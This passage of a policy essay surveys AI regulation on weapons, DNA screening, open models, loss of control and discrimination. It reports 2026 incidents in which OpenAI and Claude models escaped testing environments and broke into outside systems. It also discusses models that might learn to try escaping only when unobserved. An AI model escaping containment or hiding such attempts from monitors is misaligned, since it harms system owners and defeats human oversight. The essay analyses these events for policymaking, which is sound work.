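5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Stricter DNA screening is feasible now, while a new vaccine would take much longer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The laboratory evidence comes from mid-2025 models, and a group with some training may gain more than the novices did.

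On this analysis, the added risk is plausible but unproven, and the cheapest response is to strengthen DNA screening. Lawmakers can use the method without waiting for proof, but they have to specify which threat they are addressing, because a rule aimed at novices may do little about trained groups.

The estimate of how much risk a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that five successive models each make an attacker 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the model before. Together they multiply the chance of success by about 3.7 (1.3⁵), but comparing each model only with its predecessor would hide that total, because no single increase looks alarming. California's SB 53 avoids this problem because it excludes only information that people could find without a general-purpose AI model.

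### Open models and the fear of entrenchment

Many open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, think that the fear of AI-made weapons is overblown and that rules will mainly protect large companies. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the law already forbids the crimes people worry about and that defenders can use AI too. He expected big AI companies to use public fear to get a government-protected cartel. People who hold this view also think that slowing AI would harm people by delaying medical advances.

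David Sacks, an investor Donald Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

The laboratory results partly support the sceptics, but criminal law is a weak way to reduce weapons risk. It may not deter an attacker who expects to die, and it does not require developers to test their models.

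The worry that rules would entrench large AI companies is more serious. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that OpenAI proposes requirements that a rich laboratory already meets, while a smaller firm would have to build a department to comply. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

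How much a rule burdens small firms and volunteers depends on which developers it covers. SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from the largest frontier developers, so most start-ups avoid its heavier duties. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a statement of OpenAI's own position, Lehane (2026) also wants requirements to apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier, and opposes turning them into "open-weights policy by another name". Requiring a licence for every model would burden small firms and volunteers much more.

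The best reply to the open-source case is that nobody can recall a released model. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model privately and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. If a hosted model proves more dangerous than it appeared in testing, the company can add a filter or withdraw it, but people who have downloaded an open model can keep using their copies. This justifies more caution before release, but only for models that add substantial risk. Lehane notes that most open models compete on cost and control rather than on frontier capabilities.

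Rules on American companies also cannot keep a capability scarce for long. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers on a vast scale and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Its own research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological capabilities even when the collected answers contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has an interest in making this claim. If it is right, model rules mostly delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and their value depends on what governments do in the meantime.

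### Chatbots, design tools and DNA orders

Governments can intervene at three points in the development of a biological weapon: the general chatbot that explains and troubleshoots, the specialised model that designs molecules, and the company that makes the DNA.

Rules on chatbots are most effective against people with little training, who need explanations. Biological design tools, which predict or design proteins, genomes and other molecules, are more useful to experts. Most frontier laws do not cover these tools because they are specialised and comparatively small. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fiftieth of the American threshold. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data, although no frontier law required them to do so.

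Researchers from six universities have warned that other developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Some of these models could design sequences that evade DNA suppliers' order-screening software.

The distinction between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. RAND has tested how well AI agents, which are general-purpose models that carry out tasks by themselves, can operate biological tools. An agent that does this reliably lets a user with little expertise use software built for specialists. A chatbot could then appear safe when tested only on its own knowledge but be dangerous in combination with a tool, so testers need to examine the two together.

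DNA screening works whichever AI model an attacker used, including a foreign or downloaded one. The supplier checks each order for dangerous sequences and verifies that the customer is legitimate. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asking lawmakers to make screening compulsory. Executives of DNA companies signed too, as did Kapoor, the co-author of the marginal-risk method. The letter calls the evidence on current AI risks "genuinely mixed" and argues that the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI. It also asks suppliers to keep records so investigators can trace an attacker who splits an order into harmless-looking pieces.

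Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a federal bill on DNA synthesis screening in February 2026. California's AB 1864, which became law on 30 September according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), applies federal screening standards to DNA suppliers and to makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories print their own DNA. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

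DNA screening has clear limits, though. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report probably already had samples of the virus, so would not have needed to order its genome. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons. The forecasters expected DNA screening and protections on AI models together to cut the risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds, so their estimate does not show which of the two matters more.

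### Federal policy since 2023

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 acted at all three places. It required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold. The order also led to a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

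Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duties. In May he ordered officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. A year later, California's AB 1864 still relied on the September 2024 version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026). Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models but called for enforceable DNA screening at federally funded institutions. It also asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Many accelerationists want something close to this approach, with controls on the materials and models left largely free.

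Quartz (2026) reported that by June 2026 Trump had signed another order on AI, which relies on voluntary measures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that Amodei wanted it to make testing mandatory.

OpenAI also endorsed three biology bills in Congress on 15 September 2026, the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026). It said the bills would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses. Judging by their titles, at least two of the bills deal with biological data rather than chatbots. OpenAI also supported the part of the FRONTIER Act that requires independent evaluators to assess the largest developers' models.

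### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is a practical test of the argument for a short list. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's size threshold, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

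A model that could help novices make nerve gas would not qualify, even though Anthropic reported moderate uplift in planning a chemical attack. The word "imminent" narrows the power further. If a test showed that a model could guide a beginner through rebuilding a virus, but nobody knew of a plot, the Commerce Department might struggle to prove that an attack was imminent, even though the danger was real. If the developer then released the weights, the department could not retrieve them with a later order.

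The procedure drew at least as much criticism as the list. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to its judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because evaluators could certify themselves, but credited it with better provisions on company security and automated AI research.

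Hashim also criticised the draft's rigidity. It would override state frontier laws and never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Yet Clark has said that AI might fully take over its own improvement as early as 2027. A short list of harms protects companies from arbitrary officials but slows the response to unlisted dangers. Anthropic has reason to value that protection, since Hashim describes it as the target of "a capricious executive branch". But Congress could keep the list short and still drop the imminence requirement, or let an agency update the tests.

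Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" from the framework the company had promoted since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). After several days of criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections, but did not commit Anthropic to changing the conditions for blocking a model.

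## What does a focus on weapons leave out?

A focus on weapons leaves two other groups of harms poorly covered. Frontier AI laws cover loss of control, but use casualty thresholds that suit weapons much better. They mostly omit discrimination, surveillance and harm to workers, although there is little evidence that concern about catastrophes has kept legislatures from addressing these harms in other laws.

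### Escapes that injure nobody

A weapon does its harm when someone uses it, so the number of casualties is a fair measure of an attack. When a developer loses control of a model, the model's escape can be a warning even if nobody is hurt. Suppose a model breaks out of a test through a security flaw and reaches an idle server, when it could as easily have reached a hospital network. The developer has the same flaw to fix in both cases, but only the hospital case could meet a casualty threshold. Waiting for casualties is most dangerous if a model copies itself onto other people's computers, because it may be impossible to shut down by the time anyone is hurt.

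The threshold weakens developers' planning duties less than their reporting duties. SB 53 requires large developers to assess foreseeable risks, and an escape that causes no harm can still be evidence of one. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the government. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list the same four kinds of incident but attach different conditions to them.

| Event | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
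|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Always | Always |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same condition |
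| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |

Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report a model's escape if nobody was hurt, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way described. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would remove the injury requirement and start the reporting period once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred.

The government's power to act is narrower. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which again applies SB 53's threshold for casualties and damage. The secretary would have to show that the harm was foreseeable and close, though it need not have happened yet. The bill also gives officials no power to demand documents after an incident, so they could learn of an escape within three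 days but would still depend on the developer to explain it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Hugging Face had already published its own report five days earlier. SB 53's entry on loss of control would probably not have required OpenAI to report the incident, because it compromised computers but injured no one.

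European law did not guarantee a report either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

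Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. In its own assessment, Anthropic also faulted the models for dismissing signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

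These cases are harder to classify than the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic had left a way out, so a lawyer could argue that its models never evaded anyone's control, although the result was the same for the owners of the systems. A law that counted only deliberate escapes would miss such accidents, but counting every unauthorised action might give officials too many trivial reports to handle.

### What Congress proposed

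The incidents changed the debate in Congress. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in an announcement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such an escape "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Kelley reported in August that another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to go beyond reporting and include language on containing models. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mehta (2026) blamed both the laboratories' security practices and the rules that govern them.

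Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's disclosure. Like SB 1047, it would require the largest developers to be able to cut off users and shut a model down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order anything from slowing a model to a full shutdown, and ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Developers would also have to preserve model weights and records so that investigators could determine what happened. The bill would generally apply to systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

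Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a broader "duty of care". *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Nobody had yet settled what "reasonable" meant. A general duty could cover dangers that legislators had not thought to list, but companies would find it harder to know whether they were complying. President Trump said that existing powers were adequate.

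The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) traces this burst of activity mainly to fears that developers were losing control of their models, rather than to concerns about weapons. The Senate talks gained further momentum when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade.

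### Is loss of control too vague to regulate?

One objection to giving loss of control equal weight is that a model's help with weapons is easier to define and to measure in uplift trials. Loss of control has no similar experiment, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". The Canary Institute reads the term to include any escape from a test environment, but wants Congress to say so.

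The contrast between CBRN risks and loss of control is weaker than it looks. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are no agreed methods for evaluating either one. Even the Active Site trial left it uncertain how much AI helps. Evidence on weapons also comes mainly from trials and forecasts, whereas investigators can now study several real break-ins by AI models.

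Measurement does create a problem specific to loss of control. If every escape leads to a federal report, developers have a strong reason to train their models not to escape. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a model might instead learn to try only when nobody is watching, and that reports would fall in either case. Regulators can't treat that fall as proof of safety, so they would need independent testers to look for hidden attempts. This is a reason to write better rules rather than to leave loss of control out of the law.

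### The argument about crowding out

American frontier laws don't cover discrimination, surveillance or exploitation at work. Among the best-known critics of these priorities are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary future systems and ignored harm that companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands.

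They argue that lawmakers have limited time, and that work on hypothetical plagues takes it away from wrongful arrests and unfair dismissals. They also argue that describing AI as a powerful independent force flatters the companies that sell it and hides the fact that people choose to build and use these systems.

A Dutch scandal shows how much damage a simple system can do. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using risk-scoring software that took nationality into account. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The software was far below the computing threshold of a frontier law, so adding discrimination to such a law would not have protected those parents, who needed a law about how officials use software of any size.

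It is unclear whether laws on catastrophic risk make laws on everyday harms less likely. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. People who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence that worry about catastrophes doesn't displace the public's worry about immediate harms, but weaker evidence about legislatures, where committee time spent on one bill can't be spent on another.

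### Colorado's discrimination law

In May 2024, when warnings about AI catastrophe were already prominent, Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination. The law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It required developers and the organisations using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required most of those organisations to assess the effects of their systems every year.

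The law never took effect in that form. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it. In August 2025 legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. From 1 January 2027, it mainly requires organisations to tell people when such software is involved, explain unfavourable decisions to them, and let them correct errors and seek human review.

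California's catastrophic-risk legislation followed a similar path. SB 1047 would have imposed heavy duties but was vetoed, and SB 53 became law a year later with much lighter ones. Both states ended up with rules that rely largely on disclosure. If worry about catastrophes had displaced worry about discrimination, the catastrophic-risk bill would probably have kept its strong duties while the discrimination bill lost them.

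Opposition to Colorado's law also had other causes. Businesses complained about cost, and the law affected employers, lenders and hospitals across the state, whereas SB 53's main duties fall on a few rich AI companies. The Trump administration was hostile to the idea of the law. In a December 2025 executive order, it singled out Colorado and argued that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

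Other discrimination rules advanced alongside the frontier laws. Illinois passed a law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment in 2024. California's rules on automated hiring took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after Newsom signed SB 53. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft to help people sue AI developers and a senior Senate Democrat published a plan for catastrophic risks on the same day in October 2026.

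The two camps also cooperate. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen joined AI safety groups in a letter to Senate leaders. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It also partly supports the critics' case, because it treats these catastrophic-risk measures as the minimum and lists safety rules for children's chatbots only among other measures that deserve attention.

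A focus on weapons is more likely to displace other AI rules through preemption than by drawing attention away from them. Congress could pass a national law on catastrophic risk in exchange for a ban on state AI laws in general, which would remove rules like Colorado's without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this danger. It would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, but keep state laws on organisations that use AI and on protecting children. ARI would similarly leave states free to legislate on AI issues other than cybersecurity, CBRN and explosive weapons, and loss of control.

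### Shorter lists in Europe and Britain

The critics' case is stronger when an institution has to choose a short list of risks. Early drafts of the EU's Code of Practice required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protecting fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, which they had never intended. The Center for Democracy and Technology's European office also objected, and Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process.

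The final Code partly reversed this change by requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights. But discrimination still gets the same scrutiny as weapons only if the company itself judges it to be a systemic risk, so the objection remains partly valid.

Britain made the choice more openly in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities would include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, criticised the decision to exclude bias. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

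Governments that wanted faster growth and disliked rules on bias made these changes, so the changes were not a victory for people who fear AI catastrophe. The governments dropped the word "safety" from both names, and Vice President JD Vance had just told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Weapons stayed on the shortened list because few politicians object to preventing terrorism. The British institute also continued to fund research on keeping AI under control.

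The international AI summits have moved away from catastrophic risks. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, concentrated on the dangers of frontier models. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave more attention to jobs, inclusion and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, and Britain complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused on economic development and access to AI.

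The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which grew out of the Bletchley summit, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment in its first full edition, in January 2025. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI and dropped all four. The narrower report is still not mainly about weapons. It kept sections on jobs and human autonomy, and only one of its eight sections on risks covers biological and chemical weapons.

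### Who paid for the concern about bioweapons

Some critics attribute Washington's attention to bioweapons to money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and often prioritizes preventing human extinction. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, so critics saw a possible conflict of interest.

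In December, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped shape President Biden's executive order. The order's lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data fits that account.

Horizon replied that its fellows worked for their host offices and that it did not tell them what to recommend. Open Philanthropy also denied directing them. A funder can still influence policy without giving orders, by choosing which experts to support. The reporting documented money and access, but it did not show that officials would otherwise have ignored bioweapons. American governments had worried about these weapons since long before chatbots, especially after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Biden's order also told agencies to act on discrimination and the treatment of workers,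 so the funders' influence did not push those subjects out.

Funding does affect which questions researchers study. Open Philanthropy has supported SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute, two important sources of evidence on AI and biology, and there is no comparable series of large trials on AI in hiring. But the source of funding doesn't show whether the risk is real. RAND's 2024 exercise found no significant benefit from AI in planning a biological attack, which counts against the view that funding dictated the findings. Opponents of regulation have rich backers too. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Lawmakers would learn more about the danger from a large laboratory trial of current models, with independent funding and a plan published in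 advance, than from further study of who funds the research.
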